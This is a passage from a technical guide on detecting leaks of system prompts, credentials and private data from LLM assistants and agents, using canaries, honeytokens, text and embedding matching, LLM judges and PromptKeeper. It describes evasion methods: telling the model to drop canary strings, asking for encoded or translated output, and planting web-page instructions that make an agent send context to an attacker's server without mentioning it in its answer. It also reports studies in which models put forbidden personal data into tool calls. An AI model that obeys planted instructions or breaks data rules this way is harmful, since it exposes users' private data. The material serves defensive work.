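CanaryRAG seems to do far better than Vigil or Rebuff. In a test on a medical question-answering agent, searching the output for canaries caught 98.2 percent of ordinary extraction attacks. The two studies used different models, so their results aren't directly comparable, but the placement of the canaries probably matters. Xie and colleagues put them inside the retrieved passages, at the starts of sentences, and their attackers wanted faithful copies of those passages. A model copying a passage word for word is likely to copy any canary inside it.

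They also compared three positions, with all of CanaryRAG's checks switched on:

| Position of the canary | Detection, ordinary attack | Detection, attacker who knows about canaries |
|---|---|---|
| Between passages | 97.4% | 88.4% |
| At the ends of sentences | 98.1% | 93.0% |
| At the starts of sentences | 98.2% | 94.1% |

The canary's position made little difference against ordinary attacks. Against attackers who knew about the canaries, placing them between passages worked worst, probably because an attacker can take part of a passage without reaching its edge. Placing them at the start of sentences worked about as well as placing them at the end. Xie and colleagues chose the start because a canary at the end appears only after the model has printed the sentence.

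So one canary in the shop's instructions isn't enough. If a seller's planted text gets the assistant to email him the friend's order record, the email may contain nothing from the instructions. The order record needs its own canary, which would also let the shop identify which part of the context had leaked.

Even when canaries are well placed and freshly generated, an attacker who doesn't know the string can evade detection by telling the model to omit anything that looks like a random marker. Xie and colleagues tested this with CanaryRAG's second check switched off, leaving only the output search. Detection fell from 98.2 to 51.8 percent, and to 23.4 percent when the attacker asked for the output in a disguised form, such as an encoding.

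### Honeytokens

A session canary is useful only if someone checks for it in the right place. A honeytoken can still raise an alarm after the gate has missed a leak, because a thief may try to use it. Grafana Labs' *Canary tokens* (2025) describes such a case from ordinary software security. In April 2025, an intruder exploited a vulnerable automated job on GitHub to access a limited number of the company's tokens. The company found the intruder's trail through canary tokens.

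A honeytoken works only if the attacker can't recognise it. Fakes made from a simple template may have the wrong length or prefix, or fail a checksum, and an attacker who notices this can ignore them. Chauhan and Revankar (2026), in *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, propose a generator called DP-HONEY, which works as follows:

1. For each type of credential, it takes a collection of real examples and counts how often each character follows each other character. In the shop's refund codes, F would always follow R.
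2. It adds random noise to the counts, so that no single real credential has much influence on them.
3. It generates new strings that follow the noisy counts.
4. The researchers then check whether statistical tests or a small trained classifier can tell the fakes from real credentials.

The noise gives a formal guarantee called differential privacy (the DP in the name), which limits what the published counts can reveal about any one real credential. Chauhan and Revankar point out that this guarantee doesn't ensure that the fakes look real, which is why they need the tests in the last step. A generator that uses only neighbouring characters also can't get a checksum right except by luck.

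The operator sets the detector's threshold by split conformal calibration. The detector scores a set of harmless outputs, and the operator uses those scores to pick a threshold that only a chosen share of harmless outputs would exceed. This replaces tuning by hand, but it relies on future harmless outputs resembling the calibration set.

Suppose the model can see *m* real credentials and *k* honeytokens, and an attacker who can't tell them apart steals one at random. Let β be the chance that the detector misses a honeytoken that has leaked. Then

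Pr(detect) = *k*/(*m* + *k*) × (1 − β).

The first factor is the chance that the attacker picks a honeytoken, and the second is the chance that the detector notices. With 2 real credentials, 6 honeytokens and β = 0.01, the probability of detection is 6/8 × 0.99, or about 0.74. The attacker goes undetected one time in four by taking a real credential, and very occasionally because the detector misses a honeytoken. Adding honeytokens helps, but with diminishing returns. Reaching 95 percent would take 48, and no number would raise the probability above 99 percent. Removing the real credentials from the model's input works better, because with *m* = 0 every credential the attacker can steal is fake.

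Chauhan and Revankar call the formula a modelling assumption rather than a security theorem, because it depends on the attacker choosing without knowing which credential works. If he can identify the working one, for example from a label such as "the real database key", he takes it and the chance of detection drops to zero, however many fakes surround it. In their prototype, the software that runs the tools looks up real credentials in a separate store, so the visible text needs no such label.

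The shop can't easily do this for RF-7291, because the assistant has to know which code to give out. An attacker who claims that his parcel never arrived will get the real code even if the prompt also contains six fakes. Worse, the assistant might give a fake to an honest customer. Honeytokens suit credentials that the model never has to choose between.

On a small set of scenarios, the DP-HONEY detector caught every leak with no false alarms. On a broader mix of single-turn attacks from four public benchmarks, the paper's canary text detector caught only 30 percent, again with no false alarms, probably because such a detector can find a honeytoken only if the attack gets the model to print one in recognisable form. The false positive rate was measured on 1,000 harmless prompts, so the result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3 percent.

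A canary that catches 30 percent of attacks can still be a useful addition to other defences. In the same test, an input filter caught 60 percent of the attacks, and the canary caught another 22 percent that the filter missed, for a total of 82 percent. The canary added about two milliseconds to each reply and did not increase the filter's false alarm rate of 15 percent.

### Matches and silences

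A match is much stronger evidence of a leak than the lack of a match is evidence against one. Suppose, as before, that 10 of the shop's 1,000 replies are leaks, and that all 10 contain the assistant's instructions. With the recall that Gakh and Bahsi measured for their repaired canary, the gate would flag about 7 of them. It would also flag between 6 and 16 harmless replies. A flagged reply would then have a 31 to 55 percent chance of containing the instructions, at least 30 times the 1 percent chance for a reply picked at random. An unflagged reply would still have a chance of about 0.3 percent, which is only about three and a half times lower than for a random reply.

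Even the false alarms in this example expose hidden text, because the canary is itself hidden. If the prompt doesn't mention when to reveal the string, the model has less reason to print it alone, so a match is stronger evidence that other hidden text leaked with it. But the default versions of Vigil and Rebuff worked this way and missed over 99 percent of leaks, so the lack of an alarm was almost no evidence that nothing had leaked.

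A canary check is least reliable when the model leaks a single fact. Xie and colleagues designed CanaryRAG to stop attackers from reconstructing a whole collection of documents, and they don't claim that it protects individual facts. If the assistant mentions the friend's address in a sentence of its own, it would likely leave out the random string from the order record, and the gate would then find no canary and deliver the reply. To catch this leak, the gate would have to look for the address itself.

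## Comparing the response with the protected text

A gate can search replies for the protected text itself, so it does not depend on the model copying a canary. The operator then has to decide how closely a reply must match that text to count as a leak. Requiring a close match lets reworded leaks through, but loosening the requirement also blocks answers that customers need.

Suppose the shop's instructions include this rule:

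> Offer a refund without asking a manager if the order cost under £80 and the parcel is more than ten days late.

The assistant might produce any of these replies:

- A verbatim leak: "My instructions are: Offer a refund without asking a manager if the order cost under £80 and the parcel is more than ten days late."
- A paraphrase: "I can give money back on my own for orders below £80 once delivery is over ten days behind."
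- A harmless answer: "Your parcel is more than ten days late, so I can offer you a refund."

The harmless answer goes to a customer who has waited twelve days. It states part of the rule because she needs to know why she qualifies, but it doesn't reveal the £80 limit or that the assistant can skip the manager.

### Matching the words

Exact substring search checks whether the reply contains a protected string. The result is yes or no, so the operator has no threshold to set, and the search takes a tiny fraction of a second. It typically fails by missing a leak with a trivial change, such as a line break in the middle of the string.

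Normalised substring search removes differences such as capitalisation, punctuation and extra spaces from both texts before comparing them. Like exact search, it gives a yes or no answer, and it takes almost no extra computation. It still misses a copy in which one word has been changed.

A more tolerant method counts shared n-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive words. The rule has 22 words and therefore 18 runs of five words. The score is the number of those runs that also appear in the reply, and the operator chooses how many count as a leak. The gate can list the protected runs in advance, so the check takes little compute. False alarms typically come from stock phrases that appear in both texts even though nothing leaked.

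Edit distance is the smallest number of words to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. The gate compares the rule with every passage of the reply, takes the lowest distance as the score, and raises an alarm if the score is at or below a threshold such as 4. This catches a copy in which the model has replaced every fifth word, which leaves no five-word run intact. The number of steps grows with the product of the two lengths, so comparing 1,000 words of instructions with a 200-word reply takes about 200,000 steps, which is still fast for a computer. The gate typically misses a leak that keeps the words but reorders the clauses.

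| Method | Verbatim leak | Paraphrase | Harmless answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact substring | Match | No match | No match |
| Normalised substring | Match | No match | No match |
| Shared five-word runs, out of 18 | 18 | 0 | 3 |
| Edit distance from the 22-word rule | 0 | 18 | 15 |

The harmless answer is closer to the rule than the paraphrase is on both graded scores, so any threshold that catches the paraphrase also stops the harmless answer.

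Das and colleagues tested a filter that combines two of these methods. It withholds a reply that contains the whole system prompt or any run of its words above a set length. In 42 of the 45 combinations of model, prompt collection and query type they tested, fewer than 8 percent of extractions still succeeded. The three exceptions, at 15, 21 and 32 percent, all came from one collection of short prompts. Because the study counted only near-complete extractions, those that got past the filter must have stayed close to the prompt in meaning without reproducing a long enough run of it. An attacker can also ask the model to reword the prompt, a weakness that Zhang and colleagues acknowledged in their own filter, which checks for five-word runs.

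### Matching the meaning

To catch a paraphrase, the gate can compare embeddings. An embedding model turns a text into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The usual score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors,

cos(*a*, *b*) = *a*·*b* / (|*a*| |*b*|),

which is 1 when they point the same way. The gate can store the vectors for the protected text, so each reply costs one run of a small model. The paraphrase of the refund rule would probably score high, but so might the harmless answer, since both are about late parcels and refunds.

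This error is typical of embeddings. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025) describes a search for test questions in a model's training data. Texts about computer security all scored as fairly similar because they shared a vocabulary, so the developers raised their similarity threshold to 0.8 and had a language model check some of the remaining matches.

*PromptKeeper* (Jiang, Jin and He, 2024) compares the output of extraction attacks on Llama-3.1-8B with the real system prompts, using an embedding score with a maximum of 100. Attacks on the undefended model averaged 91.0, but the average was still 73.2 when the model had no system prompt to leak. A threshold therefore has to fit into the fairly narrow range between these averages, and individual replies vary around them.

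Refusals can also raise the embedding score. Yang and colleagues found that Llama-2 and Mistral often explained why they were refusing an extraction request, and these explanations resembled the prompt enough to raise it even when little had leaked.

Embeddings also miss leaks in languages the embedding model doesn't know. Jiang and colleagues built a gate around a model trained mainly on English, and an attacker could get past it by asking for the prompt in French. With this gate on Mistral, attacks averaged 80.2, compared with 73.5 when there was no prompt. A better embedding model might close this gap, though the researchers warn that a good score on one embedding measure doesn't prove a prompt is safe.

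A second language model can act as a judge instead. *Evaluation and Hardening of LLM System Instructions Against Extraction via Encoding Attacks* (2026) gives its judge the system instruction, the user's message and the reply, and asks for a verdict of leakage or no leakage. Fragments, paraphrases and encoded text all count as leakage. The researchers also had people label the replies by the same criteria and compared their labels with the judge's verdicts. A judge that returns a verdict has no numerical threshold, so its strictness depends on how its criteria are worded. The criteria here include any information that could help someone reconstruct the instruction. The shop's harmless answer is a leak under these criteria because it reveals the ten-day limit.

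A judge uses the most compute of these methods, since a large model has to read the instructions and the reply every time. It can also mistake the user's own information for a leak. Feng and Stiller (2026), in *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*, point out that a judge given only the output can't determine where protected content came from. If the woman types her friend's address and the assistant repeats it, such a judge will report a leak even though she has learned nothing. A judge that also reads her message can avoid this error. But the more outside text it reads, the more chances an attacker has to manipulate it, as Gakh and Bahsi found with the model that rates requests in Rebuff.

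Chauhan and Revankar compared several output detectors on credential theft. They used AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen harmless case. Substring search scored 0.73, fuzzy matching (which tolerates small changes) 0.80, and embeddings 0.90. Llama Guard, a general safety classifier, scored 0.85 but had the highest false positive rate, at 18 percent, compared with 8 to 11 percent for the others. These are laboratory results on one model. The 8 percent false positive rate for substring search is surprisingly high, since a search for one fixed secret should almost never match by accident. The detector may have looked for anything shaped like a credential.

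### Rules for different secrets

The shop should check for the refund code with a normalised search and raise an alarm at a single match. RF-7291 is one word, so a comparison of five-word runs would miss it, and it changes the meaning of a long reply so little that a comparison of meaning probably would too. The search can ignore capitals, spaces and hyphens, but it shouldn't look for the digits alone. An eight-digit tracking number has five places where 7291 could start, so about one random tracking number in 2,000 would contain it. Allowing for edits is also risky, because 36 other codes differ from RF-7291 by a single digit, and some of them may be public offers. Customers whose parcels are lost are entitled to the code, so the shop has to remove it from the protected text for them once its order system confirms the loss.

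For long instructions, the gate needs a rule for how much matching text should block a response. If the instructions tell the assistant to end each reply by asking whether it can help with anything else, an n-gram gate will match that sentence in every reply. The shop should leave such phrases out of the protected text and require a longer run of matching words for the rest. The harmless answer shares a run of seven words with the refund rule, so a minimum of eight would let it through and still catch the verbatim leak.

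The friend's order record is harder to check because the assistant is allowed to state some of it. The woman needs the delivery date, and she may need to know that the parcel has left Leeds, even if her friend lives there. Comparing the reply with the whole record would not distinguish these facts from the street address. The shop can instead split the record into fields, allow the date and town, and search the reply for the street and postcode.

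A simple search for "£80" doesn't suit the refund limit, because the gate would block every reply that mentions an £80 order. A judge with a narrow question, such as whether the reply reveals a spending limit for refunds, would probably work better. The shop still has to decide which part of the rule is secret before any method can protect it.

### PromptKeeper

Jiang and colleagues doubt that a direct comparison can measure partial leakage, because what a reworded fragment gives away depends on the context. PromptKeeper, which appeared in the Findings of EMNLP 2025, instead tests whether a reply looks like something the model could have written without its system prompt. For a response *r* and a prompt *p*, the two hypotheses are:

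- *H*₀: *I*(*r*; *p*) > 0, so the response carries information about the prompt;
- *H*₁: *I*(*r*; *p*) = 0, so it carries none.

*I* stands for mutual information, which measures how much one thing reveals about another. A hypothesis test normally starts from the assumption that nothing is wrong, but PromptKeeper starts from the assumption of a leak. A false positive in the paper is therefore a missed leak, whereas in a gate it is a harmless response flagged as a leak.

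The test reduces the response to one number, the average log-probability of its tokens:

*M* = (1/*n*) Σₜ log P(*r*ₜ | *p*, *q*, *r*₁ … *r*ₜ₋₁).

Here *q* is the user's query and *n* is the number of tokens. The model already computes these probabilities as it writes, so *M* costs almost nothing. If the model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, *M* is about −0.34. A more predictable response has a value closer to zero. The procedure is as follows:

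1. Before deployment, the operator collects replies that the model wrote without the prompt, and replies that leak the prompt in several languages.
2. The operator calculates *M* for every reply and fits a bell curve to each group.
3. For a new reply, the gate divides the height of the leaking curve at *M* by the height of the leak-free curve. The result is the likelihood ratio Λ.
4. If Λ is below a threshold *c*, the gate delivers the reply. Otherwise the model writes a new one from a dummy prompt.

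The operator sets *c* so that Pr(Λ < *c* | leak) = α. Jiang and colleagues use α = 0.05, so about 5 percent of leaking replies should get through if the curves are accurate. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other test with the same rate of missed leaks would let more harmless replies through. The lemma applies to the true distributions of whole replies, but PromptKeeper uses fitted curves for a single average, so the guarantee doesn't fully apply.

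Suppose leaking replies average −0.2 on this scale, harmless ones average −0.6, and both have a standard deviation of 0.1. With α = 0.05, the gate delivers replies below about −0.36 and stops about 1 percent of harmless ones. If the harmless replies that customers actually receive have a standard deviation of 0.3, the same gate stops about 22 percent of them.

Averaging also makes short secrets hard to detect. If the friend's address takes up 10 tokens of a 200-token reply and the model predicts each of them with certainty, *M* rises by only about 0.03 in this example. A gate that relied on PromptKeeper alone would probably let the address through.

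When PromptKeeper detects a leak, it writes a new reply instead of refusing, because a refusal can itself leak information. An attacker could ask the assistant to repeat a made-up refund rule with a guessed limit. If the gate refused only when the guess was close to the real limit of £80, the attacker could find that limit by trying different sums. Jiang and colleagues demonstrated this with a writing assistant whose hidden limit was 100 words. The version that blocked its output did so only for guesses near 100, while the version that wrote a new reply repeated every guess.

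The new reply comes from the dummy prompt, which has the same length and language as the real one but contains only general instructions. The attacker receives what a model with no secret in its prompt might have written. A customer who triggers a false alarm also gets this kind of reply, which leaves out the shop's refund rules.

Jiang and colleagues reported that PromptKeeper gives strong protection. On Llama-3.1-8B, extraction attacks averaged 73.1 on the embedding score, almost the same as the 73.2 for a model without a prompt. They also rated how well replies followed the system prompt and found a good balance between protection and usefulness. Raising α improved usefulness but slightly weakened protection.

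The shop may not be able to use PromptKeeper. Nayan, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks*, note that defences of this kind need access to some combination of the response, the protected text, statistics from the model and control over generation. Companies that rent out models often withhold the full token probabilities. The curves also apply to only one fixed prompt, but the shop's hidden context changes whenever the application fetches an order record. Jiang and colleagues suggest storing curves for a set of prompt templates or estimating the probabilities with a smaller model, but leave the second idea to future work.

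### LeakBench

Yang and colleagues tested PromptKeeper and six other defences on LeakBench, the benchmark they also used for AREA. It contains 50 system prompts and 200 adversarial queries for each of three models. The queries come from online collections, handcrafted attacks in earlier research, and an automated method that optimises the wording. LeakBench also includes about 100 ordinary questions for each prompt, about 5,000 in total, to test how a defence affects normal use.

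The benchmark has four measures:

- Prompt Leaking Similarity, in which GPT-4.1 compares the output with the real prompt and scores the leakage from 1 to 10.
- Semantic Similarity, an embedding score for the same comparison.
- Response Utility Score, in which GPT-4.1 rates from 1 to 10 how useful a reply to an ordinary question is and how well it follows the system prompt.
- Functional Consistency, in which GPT-4.1 compares the reply with one from the undefended model. It scores accuracy, completeness, tone, sentiment and meaning from 1 to 10 and takes the average.

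Four of the defences change only the wording of the prompt. Random Insertion adds rare or irrelevant tokens around it, Repeated Prefix puts a long meaningless sequence before it, Fake Prompt adds a decoy instruction, and Only Local Lookup tells the model to refer only to short passages. PromptObfuscation and SysVec replace the readable prompt with trained vectors. The first table gives Prompt Leaking Similarity and then Semantic Similarity, and lower is better for both.

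| Defence | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random Insertion | 5.37 / 0.69 | 6.02 / 0.72 | 5.40 / 0.69 |
| Repeated Prefix | 5.66 / 0.64 | 5.63 / 0.61 | 5.67 / 0.64 |
| Fake Prompt | 5.51 / 0.66 | 6.20 / 0.72 | 5.25 / 0.65 |
| Only Local Lookup | 6.08 / 0.69 | 7.09 / 0.75 | 6.39 / 0.66 |
| PromptKeeper | 2.58 / 0.36 | 5.85 / 0.57 | 2.53 / 0.31 |
| PromptObfuscation | 1.14 / 0.33 | 1.12 / 0.16 | Not applicable |
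| SysVec | 1.08 / 0.24 | 1.11 / 0.14 | 1.95 / 0.31 |

The second table gives Response Utility Score and then Functional Consistency, and higher is better for both.

| Defence | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random Insertion | 7.24 / 7.01 | 7.13 / 6.88 | 6.00 / 6.76 |
| Repeated Prefix | 7.40 / 7.27 | 7.42 / 7.03 | 6.26 / 7.09 |
| Fake Prompt | 7.11 / 6.63 | 7.21 / 6.59 | 6.30 / 6.75 |
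| Only Local Lookup | 7.63 / 6.81 | 7.59 / 6.66 | 7.09 / 7.05 |
| PromptKeeper | 3.99 / 4.92 | 5.57 / 5.82 | 4.45 / 4.73 |
| PromptObfuscation | 4.34 / 4.49 | 5.34 / 5.16 | Not applicable |
| SysVec | 3.98 / 5.03 | 4.36 / 5.58 | 4.13 / 5.12 |

On Llama-2-7B, PromptKeeper lowered the leakage score to 2.58, compared with 5.37 to 6.08 for the defences that change the prompt's wording. But its utility was only 3.99, compared with 7.11 to 7.63 for those defences. The trade-off was similar on Mistral-7B. On Llama-3.1-8B, PromptKeeper was a poor choice because its leakage score of 5.85 was slightly worse than the 5.63 for Repeated Prefix, and it reduced utility far more.

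Yang and colleagues attribute the loss of utility to false alarms. PromptKeeper relies on the likelihoods of harmless replies lying close together, but the questions in LeakBench are open-ended and the replies vary much more. This is the same problem as the wider standard deviation in the shop's example. The explanation is convincing because each false alarm produces a reply that ignores the system prompt, which lowers the utility score.

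PromptKeeper had its highest leakage score on Llama-3.1-8B but also its highest utility, which suggests that it flagged fewer replies there, both leaking and harmless. More false alarms therefore can't explain why so many leaks got through on that model. Jiang and colleagues had tested the same model with only 16 extraction queries, six of which asked for a translation of the prompt. Their leaking curve also came from replies that revealed the prompt in several languages, so the attacks in their test resembled the calibration examples. LeakBench has a wider range of attacks, and leaks that look different from the calibration examples may have fallen on the non-leaking side of the threshold.

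### How many alarms are real

Because leaks are rare, most of a gate's alarms can be false even when its false positive rate looks small. An ordinary output filter that Chauhan and Revankar tested caught 55 percent of credential attacks, with a false positive rate of 8 percent and a delay of about 50 milliseconds. Suppose the shop installs a gate with the same detection and false positive rates, and 1 reply in 1,000 leaks something. Out of 100,000 replies, 100 are leaks, and the gate flags 55 of them. It also flags 8 percent of the 99,900 harmless replies, or 7,992. About 0.7 percent of its alarms are real (55 of 8,047).

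If π is the share of replies that leak, *R* the recall and *F* the false positive rate, then the share of alarms that are real is

π*R* / (π*R* + (1 − π)*F*).

At this recall, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.055 percent, or one harmless reply in 1,800, for half the alarms to be real. Few tests are large enough to confirm a rate that low. Chauhan and Revankar's canary detector caught 30 percent of attacks, but its false positive rate could still be as high as about 0.3 percent. At that rate, only 9 percent of its alarms would be real.

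The same gate's alarms are much more reliable when leaks are common. If half the replies in an attacker's session leak something, about 87 percent of the alarms from the 55 percent gate are real. So several alarms in one session are more informative than the same number spread across many customers, as long as harmless sessions don't also produce clusters of false alarms.

The shop could also send only the flagged replies to a judge. Suppose the judge confirms 90 percent of the real leaks and clears 95 percent of the harmless replies. About 50 real leaks and 400 false alarms would remain, so 11 percent of the remaining alarms would be real, and the shop would pay for about 8,000 judgments instead of 100,000. This estimate assumes that the filter and the judge make unrelated mistakes, but a harmless answer that resembles the refund rule could mislead both. The 45 leaks that the filter missed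 would also not reach the judge.

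## Where the gate stands and what it does after a match

A gate checks only the text that passes through it. Once the shop's assistant can use tools, much of what it writes goes to a courier, a log or a later session instead of to the customer who asked about her parcel.

### One turn of an agent

An agent is a language model that an application runs in a loop. The model writes either an answer or a tool call, which names a tool and the values to give it. The application carries out the call, adds the result to the model's input and runs the model again. The woman's question might lead to this turn:

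1. The model writes out some reasoning and restates the friend's order record in it.
2. The model calls the courier's tracking service with the order number and the friend's postcode.
3. The application adds the courier's reply to the model's input.
4. The model writes the answer, with a link to the tracking page and a small map.
5. The application records the whole turn in a log.
6. The application saves a note about the woman for her next conversation.

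| Where text leaves | Who may receive it | Why a gate on the answer may miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Visible answer | The woman | The gate covers this |
| Tool-call values | Whoever runs the tool | The application sends the call before the answer exists |
| Links and images | Whoever runs the server in the address | The gate may search the visible words but not the address behind them |
| Reasoning | The woman, if the application displays it, or anyone who gets a stored copy | It is separate from the answer |
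| Logs | Staff and outside logging companies | The log may keep the text as it was before the gate changed it |
| Stored memory | Anyone whose later session loads the note | The note is not part of the answer |

Images need particular care because a browser fetches them as soon as it displays the reply. The request contains the image's full address, so any data in that address reaches the server without a click. A link usually sends nothing until someone clicks it, though some applications fetch links early to show a preview. The shop can avoid most of this risk by displaying images only from its own servers.

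Each exit needs its own list of protected text, because the courier needs the friend's postcode but the woman shouldn't get it. A later section covers the access rules behind these lists.

The shop should check a note for the order record's canary before saving it, because the note may come up weeks later, when the gate no longer searches for that string.

Reasoning can leak even if nobody can read it at first. In August 2026, Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues reported in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* that encrypted reasoning in publicly shared agent logs had contained credentials and personal data, some of which did not appear in the visible conversation. They also reported that providers had since largely fixed the weakness.

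Hidden text can also get out without passing through a model. Saltman (2026), in *WhatsApp's Hidden Notes Told AI Not to Recommend a Regulator*, describes 102 blocks of text that his privacy company, Redact, found in the code of 80 of WhatsApp's 545 help pages. Browsers did not display them. Most were harmless, but one told an AI not to recommend a data protection regulator to users who could not delete their accounts. WhatsApp told WIRED that the blocks were instructions for its support chatbot and that a bug had put them in the pages. They were gone by 18 October 2026. Infobae's *Un fallo expuso instrucciones secretas del chatbot de WhatsApp* (2026) reports that the company's spokesman did not say how long they had been exposed or whether other companies' chatbots had read them. A gate on the chatbot's answers could not have caught this leak. WhatsApp might have caught it by putting a random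 marker in the stored guidance and regularly searching its own website for that marker.

### Protected values in tool calls

In *The Claws in Plain Sight*, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested how often models put protected information into tool calls. In each session, they gave the model an invented customer's age, gender, income bracket and occupation, and asked it to prepare neutral background for a product offer. The tool had fields for all four values, but the study's rules did not allow the model to send them. In most sessions, the task materials included a memo claiming that the values were required.

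The team tested each of four versions of the privacy rule under six levels of pressure, from empty fields with no memo to a claimed order from a compliance manager. They ran all 24 combinations once on each of five model configurations, two from DeepSeek and three from Anthropic's Claude family, for 120 sessions. A session counted as a leak if the tool call contained at least one of the four values.

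| Privacy rule in the prompt | Leaks in 30 sessions | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 66.7% | 48.8–80.8% |
| Use as little personal data as possible | 18 | 60.0% | 42.3–75.4% |
| Do not send these four values | 14 | 46.7% | 30.2–63.9% |
| Do not send them for this purpose or to this recipient, whatever a memo claims | 8 | 26.7% | 14.2–44.4% |

The most detailed rule seems to help a good deal, but all of the net improvement came from the DeepSeek models, which leaked in all 12 sessions with no rule and in none of the 12 with the most detailed one. The Claude models leaked in 8 of 18 sessions under each condition. A developer who tested the rule on only one family would get a misleading idea of how it works on the other.

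When a model leaked, it usually leaked most of the profile. The 60 leaking sessions contained 195 copied values, an average of 3.25 out of four. The DeepSeek models accounted for 26 of those sessions. None of the responses in those 26 sessions mentioned making an exception to the rule, so searching the models' explanations for such an admission would have missed them all.

The sample is small, and the intervals understate the uncertainty because they are calculated as if the 30 sessions in each row were independent. All five models received the same six scenarios, and every scenario used the same invented task. The software could not extract a tool call from 11 of the 120 responses, which could not count as leaks but stayed in the total. Ten of those 11 responses came from Claude Haiku 4.5, which leaked in 21 percent of all its sessions but 36 percent of those with a readable call. The team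 captured the calls without sending them, so the study measures what models try to send.

Dong and colleagues also checked whether a protected value could affect a call without appearing in it. They gave the two DeepSeek models three different incomes under a rule against using income, and the models chose the same product tier in all 60 calls. When the rule allowed the models to base the tier on income, they did so in all 30 calls, which shows that the test could have detected an influence. The rest of the text varied even between calls with the same income, so a difference between two calls is not by itself evidence of a leak.

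### Requests that the answer doesn't mention

In a real attack, the tool call may go to an attacker's server while the user gets a good answer. *Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) tested this with an agent built on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The user always asked for a summary of a web page, and an instruction planted in the page led the agent to send information from its context to a server the researchers controlled.

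The experiment covered 16 versions of the attack, with 30 runs of each. In 423 of the 480 runs, or 88.1 percent, at least one request reached the server (the paper's abstract gives the probability as 0.89). The final answer looked harmless in 95 percent of those 423 runs, so a gate on the answer could have caught only about 21 of them. In 120 further runs with ordinary pages, the agent never contacted the server.

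The agent's requests to the server did not always contain the secret. Half the versions asked for everything in one request, and in 97 percent of those runs the first request contained sensitive data. The other half split the secret between requests, and the agent contacted the server in 77 percent of those runs, but the first request contained sensitive data in only 26 percent.

These rates are high partly because the test favoured the attacker. The secret was plainly visible in the model's context, and the system prompt contained little except instructions for using the tool. A larger model might resist better, though Lan and colleagues point out that a model that is better at following instructions might also be more likely to follow planted ones. The finding about silent leaks should generalise better than the 88 percent figure, because a model can make a request without mentioning it.

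The team then tested several defences against one version of the attack, with 30 runs for each. Telling the model to ignore instructions from web pages reduced the success rate from 100 to 67 percent. Marking the web text as untrusted made no difference on its own, but combining the two measures reduced the rate to 57 percent. An allowlist, which lets the agent contact only approved domains, blocked every request, even though the model tried to send one in every run.

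An allowlist works because it doesn't depend on the model. If the shop's assistant can contact only the courier, a seller's planted text can't make it send the friend's record to the seller's server. However, the researchers chose a domain that was plainly off the list, and they warn that an attacker might compromise an approved site and go through that instead. An allowlist also doesn't check what the assistant sends to the courier.

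Two filters that checked the content of requests also brought the success rate to zero, but those results are harder to interpret. With a filter for words such as "password", the model tried to send a request in only 23 percent of runs, and with a filter for random-looking strings it never tried. A filter that acts after the model has written a request shouldn't affect how often the model writes one. The paper suggests that the model avoided random-looking strings while the filter was on, but does not explain how information about the filter could have reached the model.

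### Holding back a streamed reply

If an application streams its replies, displaying the text as the model writes it, the gate can't take back what it has already sent. The application could clear the screen, but the user's browser has received the words and the user may have read or copied them.

CanaryRAG solves this by holding back whole buffers, but a search for a fixed string can hold back less. If the gate is searching for a 24-character key and the first 23 characters have arrived, the next one could complete the match, so the gate must still be holding all 23 to keep the user from seeing any of the key. An exact search must hold back *L* − 1 characters, where *L* is the length of the longest protected string. At 200 characters a second, holding back 23 characters delays the text by about a tenth of a second.

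If the search ignores spaces and hyphens, the gate should not count them towards the 23 characters. Otherwise the model could print the key with a space after every character, and the gate would release the start of the key before the end arrived.

A gate could send ordinary text sooner by holding back only an ending that matches the start of the key. But the stream would then pause longer when a reply contained more of the key. In principle, an attacker could use those pauses to test a guess one character at a time. Always holding back the same amount of text prevents this attack.

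Checks on meaning need longer passages. The shop's refund rule takes a whole sentence, and a paraphrase might spread it over two. If the gate sends each sentence as soon as it passes, the £80 figure may already be on the screen before the next sentence shows that it is the refund limit. PromptKeeper averages over the entire reply, so it can't give a result until the model has finished. At 50 tokens a second, the customer waits about five seconds before seeing any of a 200-word reply.

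The shop could stream replies in sessions without protected context and hold the complete reply in the others. Tool calls don't raise this problem, because the application normally has to wait for the whole call before carrying it out.

### Block, redact, rewrite or end the session

Blocking is the safest action after a match because none of the suspect text gets out. It also withholds the whole answer from an honest customer. Blocking is usually acceptable for a tool call to an unknown recipient, but a customer who wants to know where her parcel is will probably ask again.

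Redaction removes only the matched text and keeps the rest of the reply. If the assistant writes that the parcel will reach the friend's street on Friday, the gate can remove the street and leave the day. This works well for addresses and codes, which have a clear beginning and end, but badly for a paraphrased rule, because a judge that returns only a verdict doesn't identify the words to remove. The gate should use a mask of fixed length, since a mask as long as the secret would reveal the secret's length. Removing a value from a tool call may leave the call incomplete, so the monitor that Dong and colleagues propose checks the format again after any removal.

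Regeneration, which has the model write another reply after a match, can allow the conversation to continue after an accidental leak. But if the protected text stays in the model's input, regeneration can give an attacker more chances to extract it. Suppose the attacker's request makes every draft leak, and the gate misses 10 percent of leaks at random. The chance that a leak gets past the gate is 10 percent with one draft, and 27 percent if up to two more drafts are allowed after a match. The application should therefore remove the protected text from the model's input and the rejected draft from the conversation before it requests another draft.

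Ending the session stops an attacker from building on what he has already learned, but it is a harsh response to a single uncertain alarm. With a false positive rate of 8 percent per reply, a harmless conversation of ten replies has a 57 percent chance of triggering at least one false alarm, if the alarms are independent. The shop should end the session only after a canary match or a series of alarms. It should also cancel any code that may have leaked.

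For tool calls, the application can ask a person to approve a suspicious request. In the monitor from Dong and colleagues, an approval applies only to the exact call the person saw, and changing any value cancels it. Lan and colleagues doubt that asking for approval of every request would work, because people can't tell a genuine technical check from a fake one and the constant questions would defeat the purpose of an agent.

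When the gate blocks a tool call, the application usually reports the failure to the model. If the error message quotes the text that matched, it puts the secret back into the conversation. If the model is following a planted instruction, a detailed explanation could also help it rewrite the call to get past the gate. The application should report only that the call failed and limit the number of retries. The alarm log should record which protected item matched, without copying it.

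### When the gate itself fails

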